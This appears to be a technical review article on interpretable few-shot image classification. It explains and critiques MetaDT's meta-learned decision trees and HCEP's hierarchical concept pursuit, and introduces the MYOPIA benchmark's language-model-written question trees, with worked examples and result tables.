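Zhang and colleagues also describe a hybrid, which averages the tree's probabilities with those of an ordinary cosine classifier:

P(fused) = λ P(tree) + (1 − λ) P(cosine)

MetaDT uses a λ of 0.8 for one-shot tasks and 0.1 for five-shot tasks. The reasoning is that the hierarchy helps most when images are very scarce, while a cosine classifier benefits more from each additional image.

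With λ at 0.1, the tree contributes a tenth of the result, so its path may lead to a different class from the final answer. For example, suppose the tree gives the scores above and a cosine classifier gives malamute 0.5 and lion 0.3. With λ at 0.8, lion gets 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.40 and malamute gets 0.30. With λ at 0.1, lion gets 0.31 and malamute 0.48, so the hybrid predicts "malamute" although the tree's best path ends at "lion". Zhang and colleagues recommend the hybrid only to users who care about accuracy alone, and the tree by itself to anyone who wants explanations.

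### The outer loop: practice tasks

The inference network learns in two nested loops, a scheme taken from model-agnostic meta-learning (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). The scheme aims to find starting weights that need only a few adjustments for a new task.

Both loops reduce the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the tree gives to the correct class. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss for the lion above is −ln(0.42) = −ln(0.7) − ln(0.6) ≈ 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87. Each choice on the correct path therefore adds its own term to the loss, and here the choice between lion and canine adds the larger one. Training works on the intermediate choices as well as the final answer, unlike ordinary training of a flat classifier.

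One round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a practice task from the base classes, with a support set and labelled query images.
2. Build the tree from WordNet and compute its vectors with the current weights.
3. Measure the loss on the support images and adjust the weights to reduce it, 25 times in a row. This is the inner loop.
4. Classify the query images with the adjusted tree and measure the loss again.
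5. Change the starting weights so that the loss in step 4 would have been lower.

Each adjustment in the inner loop is a step of gradient descent:

θ′ = θ − 0.05 × ∇L(θ)

In this formula, θ stands for the weights of the inference network, L for the loss on the support images, and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate, 0.05, sets the step size. The outer loop uses a much smaller learning rate of 0.0001. By then the feature extractor has finished training on the base classes, and only the inference network changes.

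A toy model with a single weight shows why the starting point matters. Let the loss be half the squared distance between the weight and its best value. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step removes 5% of the remaining distance, so 25 steps leave 0.95²⁵ ≈ 28% of it. Suppose the best values for two practice tasks are 2 and 6. Starting from 0, the weight ends up 0.55 short in the first task and 1.66 short in the second. Starting from 4, the kind of value the outer loop is designed to find, it ends up 0.55 away in both.

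The real network also needs a good start because its 3.7 million weights can fit five photographs in many ways, most of which would fail on other photographs of the same classes. Which fit gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. The outer loop evaluates each start on query images that the inner loop never used, so it favours starting weights whose adjustments also work on new images.

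### The inner loop: a new task

A task with novel classes follows the same steps, except that the query images' labels are unknown, so there is no outer update. MetaDT builds the tree, computes its first vectors from the names alone, adjusts the network on the support set and classifies the queries. The next task starts from the same initial weights.

The number of steps is larger than in practice and differs between datasets:

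| Dataset | Inner steps in practice tasks | Inner steps in new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 25 | 50 |
| CIFAR-FS | 25 | 70 |
| tieredImageNet | 25 | 150 |

Zhang and colleagues don't explain these numbers. tieredImageNet keeps whole categories out of training, so the names in its test trees probably differ more from those the network was trained on, and the first vectors are probably further off. In the toy model, 50 steps leave 8% of the original distance, 70 leave 3% and 150 leave almost nothing. Anyone using MetaDT on a new collection of images would need some labelled classes to choose the number of steps.

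MetaDT uses the support images to adjust the weights of the network that produces the tree's vectors. Adjusting the vectors directly would be simpler, since the tree for the five example classes contains 9 × 640 = 5,760 numbers. But all nodes share the network's weights, so a photograph of a malamute can also improve the vectors for "canine" and "animal", or for a node that isn't on its path. For the same reason, a misleading photograph can make the vectors of several nodes worse.

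A superclass has more training examples than a single class. In a one-shot task, all five photographs help train the choice at the root, and three of them are examples of "animal". The choice between the two dogs still directly involves only two photographs, but unlike a classical decision tree, MetaDT starts from vectors that already reflect the names "malamute" and "African hunting dog". Grass behind the malamute can still do harm, because the 50 steps that move the malamute vector towards the features of its photograph may also add some features of the grass.

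Zhang and colleagues plotted the vectors for one miniImageNet task before and after the adjustment. The adjusted vectors lay much closer to the centres of their classes and superclasses. The plot covers only one task, but it fits the intended design, in which the names provide a rough position and the photographs correct it.

### A heatmap for each choice

In the 2022 version, all nodes receive the same 640 numbers for an image. The path can show that the tree misclassified a malamute at the canine node, where it chose African hunting dog, but not which part of the photograph caused the error.

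According to the abstract of the journal version, Zhang and colleagues give each node its own classifier with visual attention, and each classifier produces a heatmap. This coloured overlay marks the regions of the photograph that most influenced the choice at that node. As a hypothetical example, the root might rely on the animal's outline and the canine node on its coat.

Visual attention generally assigns a weight to each patch of an image and takes the weighted average of the patches' features. The heatmap shows the weights. For example, a photograph might have four patches with these features: the malamute's head (4, 3, 0), its body (3, 4, 0) and two patches of grass, both (0, 0, 5). A plain average is (1.75, 1.75, 2.5), and its cosine with a malamute vector of (4, 3, 0) is 0.70. If the canine node gives the head a weight of 0.6, the body 0.3 and each patch of grass 0.05, the average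 becomes (3.3, 3.0, 0.5) and the cosine rises to 0.99. The heatmap would show a bright head, a dimmer body and dark grass. If the grass were bright instead, a user would have good reason to distrust the node's choice.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues argued that heatmaps only roughly locate the region a model relies on and don't explain why the model decided as it did. An example in AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) supports this. A network trained on the CUB bird photographs predicted Eared Grebe for one photograph and Horned Grebe for another, and one of the predictions was wrong. The two heatmaps look almost the same, and both highlight the bird.

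Putting a heatmap at each node partly answers this objection. A single heatmap for the answer "malamute" mixes the evidence that the object is an animal with the evidence about its breed, while separate heatmaps keep the two apart. The grebes would remain a problem, because the tree would probably separate two similar species only at its last node, and the heatmap there could highlight the bird's head whether the choice was right or wrong. The user would still have to work out what about the head made the difference.

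## MetaDT: what its experiments found

With one labelled image per class, MetaDT is about two points more accurate than a cosine classifier that uses the same image features. With five images per class, it is about one point less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured this on 600 random tasks from miniImageNet, each with five novel classes:

| Classifier | One image per class | Five images per class |
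|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | 66.96% ± 0.81 | 84.53% ± 0.52 |
| MetaDT | 69.08% ± 0.73 | 83.40% ± 0.51 |
| Hybrid of the two | 70.45% ± 0.81 | 84.84% ± 0.52 |

The MetaDT experiments also used two, three and four images per class. On this dataset, the tree was more accurate than the classifier without a decision path when there were two images per class, and less accurate when there were three or more.

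These figures come from the 2022 version of MetaDT. The journal version's accuracy may differ, and its abstract claims superior performance without giving numbers. The preprint is listed with the journal version's abstract, but the paper itself still contains the 2022 results. Flat classifiers have become much more accurate since then, but the comparison between a tree and a flat classifier on the same features is still informative.

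### How certain the gaps are

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for MetaDT and the cosine classifier don't overlap in either setting, although with five images they are only 0.1 points apart. This would normally be good evidence that both differences between the methods are real.

A confidence interval is weaker evidence in few-shot learning than it looks. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that researchers usually reuse the same photographs in different tasks. A common test of 600 one-shot tasks with 15 query images per class needs 48,000 photographs, but miniImageNet has only 12,000 test photographs. The interval then shows how much the result would vary with other tasks drawn from the same photographs, but not how much it would change with new photographs.

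Lafargue and colleagues recomputed such intervals without using any photograph twice. On a fungi dataset whose test set of 13,463 images is close in size to miniImageNet's, one classifier's interval grew from ±0.88 to ±1.89. If the intervals for MetaDT and the cosine classifier also doubled, they would overlap in both settings.

They recommend a paired test, which runs both classifiers on the same tasks and looks at the difference on each one. A hard task tends to be hard for both classifiers, so much of the variation cancels out:

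Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are the two accuracies on a task, and the covariance is large when they rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues report no paired test, but Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two classifiers on traffic signs, which allows a rough estimate. With the same correlation and doubled intervals, MetaDT's lead with one image would be 2.1 ± 1.3 points, and its deficit with five would be 1.1 ± 0.8 points. Both gaps are therefore probably real, but differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to trust.

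### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of MetaDT, one at a time, and tested the result on miniImageNet:

| Version | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Full MetaDT | 69.08% | 83.40% |
| Averaged prototypes, no inference network | 67.14% | 81.12% |
| No word vectors | 67.23% | 81.21% |
| No graph convolution | 66.79% | 82.18% |
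| No adjustment on support images | 57.04% | 57.07% |

The version with averaged prototypes is about the simplest tree possible. Each class gets the same prototype as in the cosine classifier, and each superclass gets an average of the prototypes below it. The two classifiers differ only in the tree, so comparing them shows its effect. With one image per class, they score almost the same, at 67.14% and 66.96%. With five, the tree version scores 3.4 points lower than the cosine classifier.

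The likely reason is that an average of unlike things doesn't closely resemble any of them. A photograph of a vase first has to match the prototype for "man-made thing", which might lie halfway between a vase and a school bus. With one image per class, the averaging partly makes up for this, because a superclass prototype combines several photographs and evens out the oddities of each. This benefit is smaller with five images per class, because the class prototypes are already averages.

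The inference network recovers 2.3 of the 3.4 points lost with five images. With one image, it adds 1.9 points, nearly all of MetaDT's lead over the cosine classifier.

These gains seem to depend on the names of the nodes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the word vectors with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the node's own position and zeros elsewhere. These vectors identify each node but carry no information about its meaning. Accuracy fell to within 0.1 points of the averaged tree in both settings, so without the names, training on practice tasks barely improved on averaging.

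The links between nodes matter too. Replacing the graph convolution with an ordinary network that treats each node separately lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with one image and 1.2 with five. A node may benefit more from its neighbours when it has fewer photographs of its own, but the difference between the two drops is too small to be sure.

The last version in the table scores nearly the same in both settings because it skips the inner loop and so never uses the support images.

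An accuracy of 57% is surprisingly good for a classifier that has no photographs of the classes in its task. In 2016, Matching Networks scored about 10 points lower with one photograph per class, though it used much older features. The first photograph of each class raises MetaDT's accuracy 12 points above what it achieves from the class names alone, and four more photographs add another 14. Zhang and colleagues rightly cite the drop to 57% as evidence that the adjustment is useful, but the same figure also shows how much of MetaDT's accuracy comes from text.

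### Knowledge that many rivals lack

MetaDT uses class names and the cosine classifier doesn't, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the tree from the effect of outside knowledge. A fairer baseline would be a flat classifier with the same features and word vectors, but the 2022 experiments don't include one.

Flat classifiers can also benefit from outside knowledge. *Epistemic Graph* (2023) adds a layer that feeds a graph of related concepts into existing few-shot classifiers. On tieredImageNet with one image per class, the layer raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' flat classifier by 1.31 points and of their version with added practice tasks by 1.12 points. These gains are smaller than MetaDT's 2.1 points on miniImageNet, but the layer doesn't require a tree.

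Zhang and colleagues compare MetaDT with several flat systems that use outside knowledge. The most accurate of them, AM3-TRAML, scored 67.10% with one image on miniImageNet and 79.54% with five, so MetaDT leads by 2.0 and 3.9 points. However, the systems don't share a feature extractor. With five images, the cosine classifier on MetaDT's features uses no outside knowledge, yet scores 5 points higher than AM3-TRAML, so MetaDT's five-image lead probably comes from its features.

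The same problem affects the comparison with FSLKT, another system that uses a class hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues say MetaDT leads by around 6 to 10 points because it uses the hierarchy better. But in their table, the tree leads by 4.7 and 9.2 points, and only the hybrid leads by 6 or more in both settings. FSLKT also uses a different type of network to extract features. MetaDT's largest lead with one image, 11.7 points, is over the Region Comparison Network, the only rival in the table that they describe as built for interpretable few-shot learning.

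### The weaker result on tieredImageNet

For the other two datasets, the best available comparison is InvEq, an earlier flat system, because MetaDT trains its feature extractor by following InvEq's method. On miniImageNet, InvEq scores within 0.2 points of the cosine classifier, so it is a reasonable substitute where Zhang and colleagues report no cosine result.

| Dataset | Superclasses not seen in training | MetaDT, one image | InvEq, one image | MetaDT, five images | InvEq, five images |
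|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 2.7% | 69.08% | 66.82% | 83.40% | 84.35% |
| CIFAR-FS | 15.0% | 79.03% | 76.83% | 88.50% | 89.26% |
| tieredImageNet | 50.4% | 70.56% | 71.87% | 85.17% | 86.82% |

The results on CIFAR-FS follow the same pattern as those on miniImageNet. The tree is about two points ahead with one image and slightly behind with five. On tieredImageNet, the tree is behind in both settings.

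Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unseen superclasses, which make up half the superclasses in tieredImageNet's test trees. If "canine" appeared in training with other breeds, the network has already learned where canine photographs lie in feature space. For a new superclass, it can use only the word vector and the neighbouring nodes. A poor vector near the root lowers the scores of all the classes below it.

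This explanation is plausible, but three datasets can't establish it. CIFAR-FS has over five times miniImageNet's share of unseen superclasses, yet the tree's advantage with one image is nearly the same (2.2 points compared with 2.3). tieredImageNet also differs in other ways. For example, it has more training classes, which probably give better features and so may leave less for the names to add. A more direct test would hide some of miniImageNet's superclasses during training and measure the loss. Outside knowledge can evidently still help on tieredImageNet with one image, since *Epistemic Graph* reports gains there.

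Recognising a newly discovered kind of object is closer to the tieredImageNet situation than to the other two. On this evidence, MetaDT would be slightly less accurate than a flat classifier at this task, even with one image per class.

### What the hybrid does to the path

The hybrid is the most accurate system in all of these comparisons. It reaches 80.14% on CIFAR-FS with one image per class and 89.84% with five. On tieredImageNet, it reaches 72.69% and 87.10%. The decision path explains less of the prediction when the tree has less weight in the hybrid, and that weight is 0.8 with one image per class and 0.1 with five.

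With one image, the tree usually determines the prediction. The cosine classifier can add at most 0.2 to another class's total, by giving that class a probability of 1. The tree's probabilities are multiplied by 0.8, so its first choice wins whenever it leads every other class by more than 0.25.

With five images, the most accurate system relies mostly on the cosine classifier, and the decision path has little influence on its predictions. The tree can add at most 0.1 to any class's score, so the cosine classifier's first choice wins whenever it leads by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The tree can change the answer only in closer cases, which improves accuracy very little. The hybrid scores 84.84% on miniImageNet, 0.3 points above the cosine classifier alone.

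### A malamute that goes wrong at "canine"

Zhang and colleagues illustrate MetaDT's explanations with two miniImageNet photographs, each classified by a four-layer tree that had one support image per class. They picked one at random from the correctly classified photographs and one from the misclassified ones. The first shows an African hunting dog, and the tree chooses correctly at every node. The second shows a malamute. The tree correctly reaches "canine" but then chooses African hunting dog.

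This helps in finding the cause of the error. The earlier choices were right, so the problem probably lies in how the tree tells the two dogs apart. With one support image per class, only two photographs directly show that difference, and either could be misleading. Adding more photographs of both dogs would be a sensible first remedy.

However, the location of this error follows from the two class names alone. Malamute and African hunting dog share all the choices down to "canine", so their scores differ only in the last factor:

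- malamute: P(canine) × P(malamute | canine)
- African hunting dog: P(canine) × P(African hunting dog | canine)

P(canine) is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that lead to that node. Whenever the tree mistakes a malamute for an African hunting dog, the canine node must have given the wrong dog a higher probability. If a cosine classifier made the same mistake, anyone could look up the two names in WordNet and find that they branch apart at "canine". The tree adds the probabilities at the nodes, which would show, for example, whether the canine node gave the two dogs nearly equal probabilities or strongly favored the wrong one.

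Few of the test tasks include this choice. miniImageNet has 20 test classes and each task uses five, so the chance that a task includes both dogs is 5/20 × 4/19 = 1/19, or about 32 of the 600 tasks. Theodo (2023), a technology company, complains that random tasks mostly combine classes that nobody would need to tell apart, such as trifle, electric guitar, mixing bowl, scoreboard and malamute, where the malamute is the only canine. MetaDT's average accuracy is therefore little evidence of how well it separates similar classes, and Zhang and colleagues don't break it down by node.

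They give even less evidence about the explanations. They judge that the choices for one photograph of an African hunting dog fit intuition, but this is their own reading and concerns only whether the path is plausible. They did not ask other people to use the paths or measure whether the paths are faithful. They also did not count how often greedy descent and soft descent give the same class, a simple check that Nauta and colleagues ran for ProtoTree, so a user can't tell how often the two disagree.

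## HCEP: finding a path through a hierarchy of concepts

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) presents HCEP, which explains a photograph with concepts that form a path through a hierarchy. MetaDT has to train a network before it can place a superclass such as "canine" among its image features. HCEP avoids this by taking its features from CLIP, a vision-language model already trained on a very large number of captioned images. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal did not design HCEP only for small training sets, but they report that its advantage over other interpretable methods is largest there.

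### Sparse coding

CLIP turns an image into a vector of 768 numbers. Sparse coding approximates this vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed collection called the dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary is called an atom and stands for a concept. A photograph of a cat might be roughly 0.6 × animal + 0.3 × furry + 0.2 × short muzzle, and these three concepts serve as the explanation.

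Formally, the aim is to find the coefficients z that minimise

|x − Dz|² + λ|z|₀

where x is the image's vector, D is the dictionary and Dz is the weighted sum of atoms. The term |z|₀ counts the coefficients that aren't zero, and λ sets the price of each extra concept.

Trying every combination of concepts would take far too long, so HCEP builds on an approximate method, orthogonal matching pursuit:

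1. Pick the atom whose cosine with the image's vector is furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.
2. Find the coefficients that bring the sum of all the atoms picked so far as close as possible to the image.
3. Subtract this sum from the image. What is left over is the residual.
4. Repeat with the residual in place of the image.

Matching pursuit treats the dictionary as a flat list, so after picking "animal" for a photograph of a cat, it may well pick "vehicle" next if "vehicle" happens to point in the direction of the residual. A conference poster by Nguyen and colleagues shows this happening with a photograph of a plow. Four of the five concepts that ordinary pursuit picked came from snowmobiles, typewriter keyboards, armour plate and shovels. The classifier still answered "plow", so checking its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanation was nonsense.

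### A dictionary of steps

HCEP changes both the dictionary and the search. Its dictionary contains the vectors of the broadest superclasses, those directly below the root. For every other node it contains the difference between the node's vector and its parent's. A class vector is then the sum of the steps from root to leaf, because everything in between cancels:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

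Each difference represents what distinguishes the child from its parent. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, adding the colour white to "bear" gives "polar bear". If the dictionary contained the class vectors themselves, the shortest explanation for a picture of a cat would be "cat".

The vectors come from photographs, although CLIP could also produce them from words. Each class's vector is the average of its training images' vectors, and each superclass's vector is the average of its children's vectors. The simplest version of MetaDT built its superclasses in much the same way, but HCEP subtracts the superclass's vector from the image's vector before moving on to the children.

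The search can move only from a node to one of that node's children. Once it has picked "animal", it can no longer pick "vehicle".

### An example with two numbers

Suppose CLIP's vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and the hierarchy had two superclasses with two classes each:

| Node | Vector | Atom in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |
| Cat | (8, 6) | cat − animal = (0, 6) |
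| Dog | (8, −6) | dog − animal = (0, −6) |
| Vehicle | (−6, 8) | (−6, 8) |
| Car | (−2, 11) | car − vehicle = (4, 3) |
| Truck | (−10, 5) | truck − vehicle = (−4, −3) |

A photograph of a cat has the vector (8, 6). Its cosine is 0.8 with "animal", 0.6 with the step from animal to cat, and 1.0 with the step from vehicle to car, which is (4, 3). Ordinary pursuit can therefore start with the car step. Since 2 × (4, 3) equals the photograph's vector exactly, the search then stops, and the explanation for the cat photograph contains only the step from vehicle to car.

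HCEP must start at the root, where it can choose only between "animal", with a cosine of 0.8, and "vehicle", with a cosine of 0. It picks "animal" with a coefficient of 1, which leaves a residual of (0, 6). The step to "cat" matches this residual exactly, so the path is "animal", then "cat".

In the last choice, the step to "dog" is (0, −6), which matches the residual just as well with a coefficient of −1. The published rule ignores the sign of the cosine, so the two options tie. This happens whenever a parent is the average of exactly two children, because the steps to those children are exact opposites. In the five-class example tree for MetaDT, every choice below the root has two options, so the rule would produce a tie at each of them. The final classifier could still get the class right, because it receives the signs of the coefficients, but the path might include the wrong animal. Allowing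 only positive coefficients would remove the ties.

### Keeping several paths open

HCEP uses beam search because greedy descent, which MYOPIA's question trees use, can't undo a wrong turn. At each round, it extends every partial path in the beam by one step and keeps a fixed number of those with the smallest residuals. A beam of one is greedy descent, and soft descent would correspond to following every path to its leaf.

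HCEP keeps several paths open at once. If a cat is sitting in a car and "vehicle" looks slightly better at the root, the "animal" path stays open and is chosen later if its next steps account for more of the image. The number of open paths, called the beam width, was 8 for ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), 16 for CIFAR-100 and 32 for the full ImageNet. On ImageNet with 12 images per class, widening the beam from 1 to 32 made the paths more accurate. The running time rose only modestly because a graphics processor can extend the paths in parallel.

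The example uses vectors of only two numbers, so a wrong path can fit as well as the right one. The path from vehicle to car also reproduces the cat exactly, with a coefficient of 0 for "vehicle" and 2 for the car step, because two vectors in different directions can be combined to reach any point in a plane. With 768 numbers and a path of at most 14 steps, a wrong path will normally leave a larger residual than the right one. The method still doesn't prevent a coefficient of zero, so a concept can appear on a path without contributing to the sum.

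### Cones and right angles

Nguyen and colleagues set out conditions for an ideal arrangement of the vectors. The first is that every subtree lies in its own cone. Each node has a maximum angle within which all its descendants must lie, and the angle between two siblings must be larger than the sum of their maximum angles. In the example, cat and dog are 37° from "animal", car and truck are 27° from "vehicle", and the two superclasses are 127° apart, so the cones don't overlap. Nguyen and colleagues prove that under this condition, no node can belong to the subtrees of two siblings.

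Each cone must be narrower than the cone that contains it. In the artificial data that Nguyen and colleagues generated for one experiment, the first cone has a half-angle of 85° and the half-angle shrinks to 0.4 times its previous value at each level, so six levels further down it is about a third of a degree. This makes classes deep in a hierarchy hard to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hyperbolic geometry, which has more room for branching trees, might suit these classes better.

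The second condition is that the step to a child is at right angles to the parent:

(child − parent) · parent = 0

The idea comes from research on language models. Making something more like a mammal shouldn't change whether it is more likely to be a cat or a dog. The steps from a node to its children should also be spread evenly, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three. Nguyen and colleagues put the number of dimensions this requires for WordNet at 37, far below CLIP's 768.

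Nguyen and colleagues tested both conditions on the averaged CLIP vectors for ImageNet. For each node, they counted how many nodes from outside its subtree fell inside its cone. In their poster, the mean was 4.25% and the median was zero. They also measured the cosine between each step and the parent it starts from. These cosines clustered around zero, while those for randomly paired nodes did not.

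The second test is weaker than it looks. Because each parent is the average of its children, the steps from a parent to its children always add up to zero, and so do their products with the parent:

Σ (child − parent) · parent = 0

The products would average zero at every node even if the vectors were random, but the products for random pairs need not average zero. Only the tightness with which the cosines cluster around zero is informative about CLIP. Both tests use averages of many photographs, so they don't measure how far a single photograph lies from its cone.

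### What the recovery result guarantees

A search can miss the right concepts even when the geometry is good. Ordinary pursuit fails on the cat example, which meets both conditions. In the abstract of the version published at CVPR in June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues claim to give sufficient conditions for recovering the true concepts. But the proof about the search uses an older condition from sparse coding theory, the exact recovery coefficient, and doesn't rely on the cones or the right angles.

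To compute the exact recovery coefficient, we first scale all atoms to length 1. For each atom that isn't on the right path, we find the combination of correct atoms closest to it and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. The exact recovery coefficient is the largest of these totals. If it is below 1, matching pursuit is certain to find the right atoms, provided that the image is an exact sum of them with no noise. In the example, the car step scales to (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.8 of "animal" plus 0.6 of the cat step. The total is 1.4, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

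Restricting the search leaves fewer wrong atoms to compare, so the largest total among them can only stay the same or shrink. In some cases this brings it below 1, which gives HCEP a guarantee that ordinary pursuit lacks. The guarantee assumes that the search has stayed on the right path so far and that there is no noise, but real photographs always have some. It also doesn't hold below the root at a node with two children, because the wrong step there is the exact opposite of the right one, which makes the total exactly 1.

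### Results on three datasets

After finding the path, HCEP passes the coefficients to a linear classifier, which multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up a score for every class. This classifier makes the final prediction, which can therefore differ from the leaf at the end of the path.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure the path separately. Precision is the share of the chosen concepts that lie on the true path, and recall is the share of the true path that the search found. In the plow example, ordinary pursuit chose five concepts, and only one of them, the step from "implement" to "tool", is on the path to "plow", so its precision is 20%. When WordNet has several valid paths to a class, they use the closest one.

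They compared HCEP with three interpretable methods:

- ordinary matching pursuit with the same dictionary
- a concept bottleneck model, which learns from labels to score every concept at once
- a hierarchical nearest-neighbour search, which moves to the closest child at each level

On artificial data with seven levels and 2,187 classes, HCEP recovered the right concepts more often than ordinary pursuit. That data came from the hierarchical model that HCEP assumes, so the results on photographs are better evidence. HCEP had the highest precision and recall of the interpretable methods on ImageNette, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its classification accuracy was comparable to theirs when it used as many concepts as the hierarchy has levels, which is four for ImageNette and five for CIFAR-100. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, another vision-language model, gave similar gains in precision and recall.

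Part of the gain in precision comes from HCEP always returning a complete path. If it mistakes a cat for a dog and returns animal, mammal, dog, two of the three concepts are still correct, because related classes share the top of their paths. Ordinary pursuit lacks this advantage when it picks unconnected concepts from across the hierarchy. But this can't explain the whole gain, because the hierarchical nearest-neighbour search also returns a complete path and still does worse than HCEP.

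### Results with few images per class

For the few-shot experiments, Nguyen and colleagues reduced ImageNet's training set to 50, 25 and 12 images per class. HCEP had higher accuracy, precision and recall than all three interpretable methods at each size. They chart these results but do not tabulate the accuracies.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that HCEP is more accurate than a concept bottleneck model because it needs labelled images only to compute averages and train a simple classifier, whereas the bottleneck model has to learn every concept from labels. Ordinary pursuit uses the same averages as HCEP, though, so its lower accuracy must have another cause. They suggest that HCEP's restricted search gives it fewer chances to pick an irrelevant concept when the averages are noisy.

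Twelve images per class is a small number for ImageNet, but it is more than twice the usual maximum in few-shot research, and with 1,000 classes it adds up to 12,000 labelled photographs. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it is 29% of the single-image error with 12 images and 45% with five. With one image, the step from "canine" to "malamute" would include everything peculiar to that photograph, such as the grass. HCEP's advantage might grow or disappear with five or fewer images per class, but the published experiments don't test this.

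The comparison with black-box methods has a larger gap. Nguyen and colleagues include a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closest average and so resembles a cosine classifier, but they omit a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's 768 numbers. HCEP trains a linear classifier on at most 14 numbers per image, derived from the same vector, so comparing these two linear classifiers would show how much accuracy HCEP loses by using the path. Nguyen and colleagues claim superior few-shot accuracy only over interpretable methods.

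### Where no hierarchy exists

For the ImageNet datasets, HCEP uses a WordNet hierarchy with 14 levels and up to 25 children per node. For CIFAR-100, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model build the hierarchy from the class names, using an existing method that prompts the model for one layer at a time. This makes HCEP usable on datasets that WordNet doesn't cover. Some fields already have suitable hierarchies, such as RadLex for radiology.

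Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that HCEP may give incorrect explanations if the generated hierarchy contains mistakes. The precision score would not reveal these mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the path treated as correct comes from the language model's own hierarchy, so a search that faithfully follows a bad grouping still gets a perfect score.

### When is a class new?

In the experiments with MetaDT, the novel classes were new in a fairly strict sense because the feature extractor had been trained only on photographs of the base classes. GloVe did include the novel classes' names.

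HCEP's few-shot experiments have no novel classes in this sense. They don't divide classes into base and novel, and CLIP learned from captioned internet images. These almost certainly included many malamutes, school buses and vases, often named in the caption. When HCEP receives 12 labelled photographs of malamutes, CLIP probably already groups such dogs together, and the photographs mainly show which group the label belongs to. The experiments therefore test learning from few labels, which is easier than learning from few images.

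For many purposes this doesn't matter. Someone sorting holiday photographs benefits from CLIP's earlier training. The comparison between HCEP and ordinary pursuit is also still valid, since both used the same vectors. But the accuracy of either method is weak evidence of how well it would classify a newly discovered species or an unusual medical scan. CLIP's features might still work in such cases, since a new beetle, for example, has legs and wing cases like other beetles. The tidy cones are less certain to carry over, because Nguyen and colleagues checked them only on familiar classes, and captions that use similar words for similar animals may have helped to produce them.

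HCEP also assumes that every image belongs to some class in its hierarchy. A photograph of an animal missing from the hierarchy would still get a path to one of the existing classes, and only an unusually large residual could warn of the error. Nguyen and colleagues suggest first using a language model to add the missing class. This works best for classes covered in the language model's training data, so a newly discovered species would need at least a good description.

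A stricter test would use classes that CLIP cannot have seen, such as species described after its training data was collected, or images from a private archive. With one to five labelled photographs per class, the test would show whether HCEP's paths remain accurate when most of the information about a class has to come from those photographs.

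## Question trees written by a language model: the MYOPIA benchmark

A language model writes MYOPIA's question trees from only a list of class names, and a vision-language model (VLM) answers the questions about each photograph. Mesabah and colleagues built the benchmark to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses by following a decision path. In their main comparison, following the tree was less accurate than asking the same VLM for the class directly, on all four datasets and with all three models.

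In these zero-shot experiments, neither the tree nor the VLM gets any labelled images for the task, so the results can't show how well a tree learns from a support set. They are still relevant to few-shot classifiers with questions at their nodes, which would also depend on a VLM answering each question correctly.

### From a list of classes to a tree

The language model (DeepSeek or GPT-4.1) starts with all the classes at the root and proposes several questions that would divide them. An evaluator scores each question on its clarity, completeness and relevance to what is visible, and on how sensibly and evenly it divides the classes. The best question becomes the node, and the procedure repeats until each branch has one class left. Finally, a person checks and corrects the tree.

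The group's earlier paper, by Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025), *Decomposing Visual Classification*, shows parts of the tree for 43 German traffic signs:

- What is the sign's primary shape?
  - triangle: Does it have an exclamation mark?
    - yes: exclamation mark warning
    - no: Does it show a left curve?
      - yes: left curve warning
      - no: (more questions)
  - circle: What colour is the circle?
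    - red and white: Does it contain numbers?
      - yes: What is the number?
        - 20: 20 kph speed limit
  - diamond, inverted triangle or octagon: (other signs)

The path for a 20 kph sign is therefore "circle", "red and white", "contains numbers", "20". The VLM receives each question in a new conversation, together with the whole image. The descent through the tree is greedy.

Human review doesn't catch every bad question. In the 2025 tree, the question of whether a sign shows a pedestrian came before the question of whether it shows a pedestrian with a child. Elmansoury and colleagues found that the tree therefore classified every sign showing a pedestrian with a child as an ordinary pedestrian sign.

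Mesabah and colleagues also ran the procedure on 20 bird species from the CUB photographs. It produced a valid tree of 18 questions, but they didn't test how accurately a VLM can classify birds with it.

### Tree against direct question

The four test sets contain 901 traffic signs, 1,000 handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 850 photographs of everyday objects from 80 categories (MSCOCO). The vision-language models (VLMs) are GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and the much smaller LLaMA-3.2 11B Vision. For the direct question, the VLM gets the image and a numbered list of all the classes, and has to reply with the number of the class it chooses.

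| Dataset | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, tree | GPT-4o's loss in points | Qwen-VL's loss | LLaMA's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 71.1% | 57.7% | 13.4 | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| Digits | 91.5% | 34.6% | 56.9 | 65.1 | 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 76.0% | 11.9 | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| MSCOCO | 72.8% | 46.7% | 26.1 | 35.2 | 20.1 |

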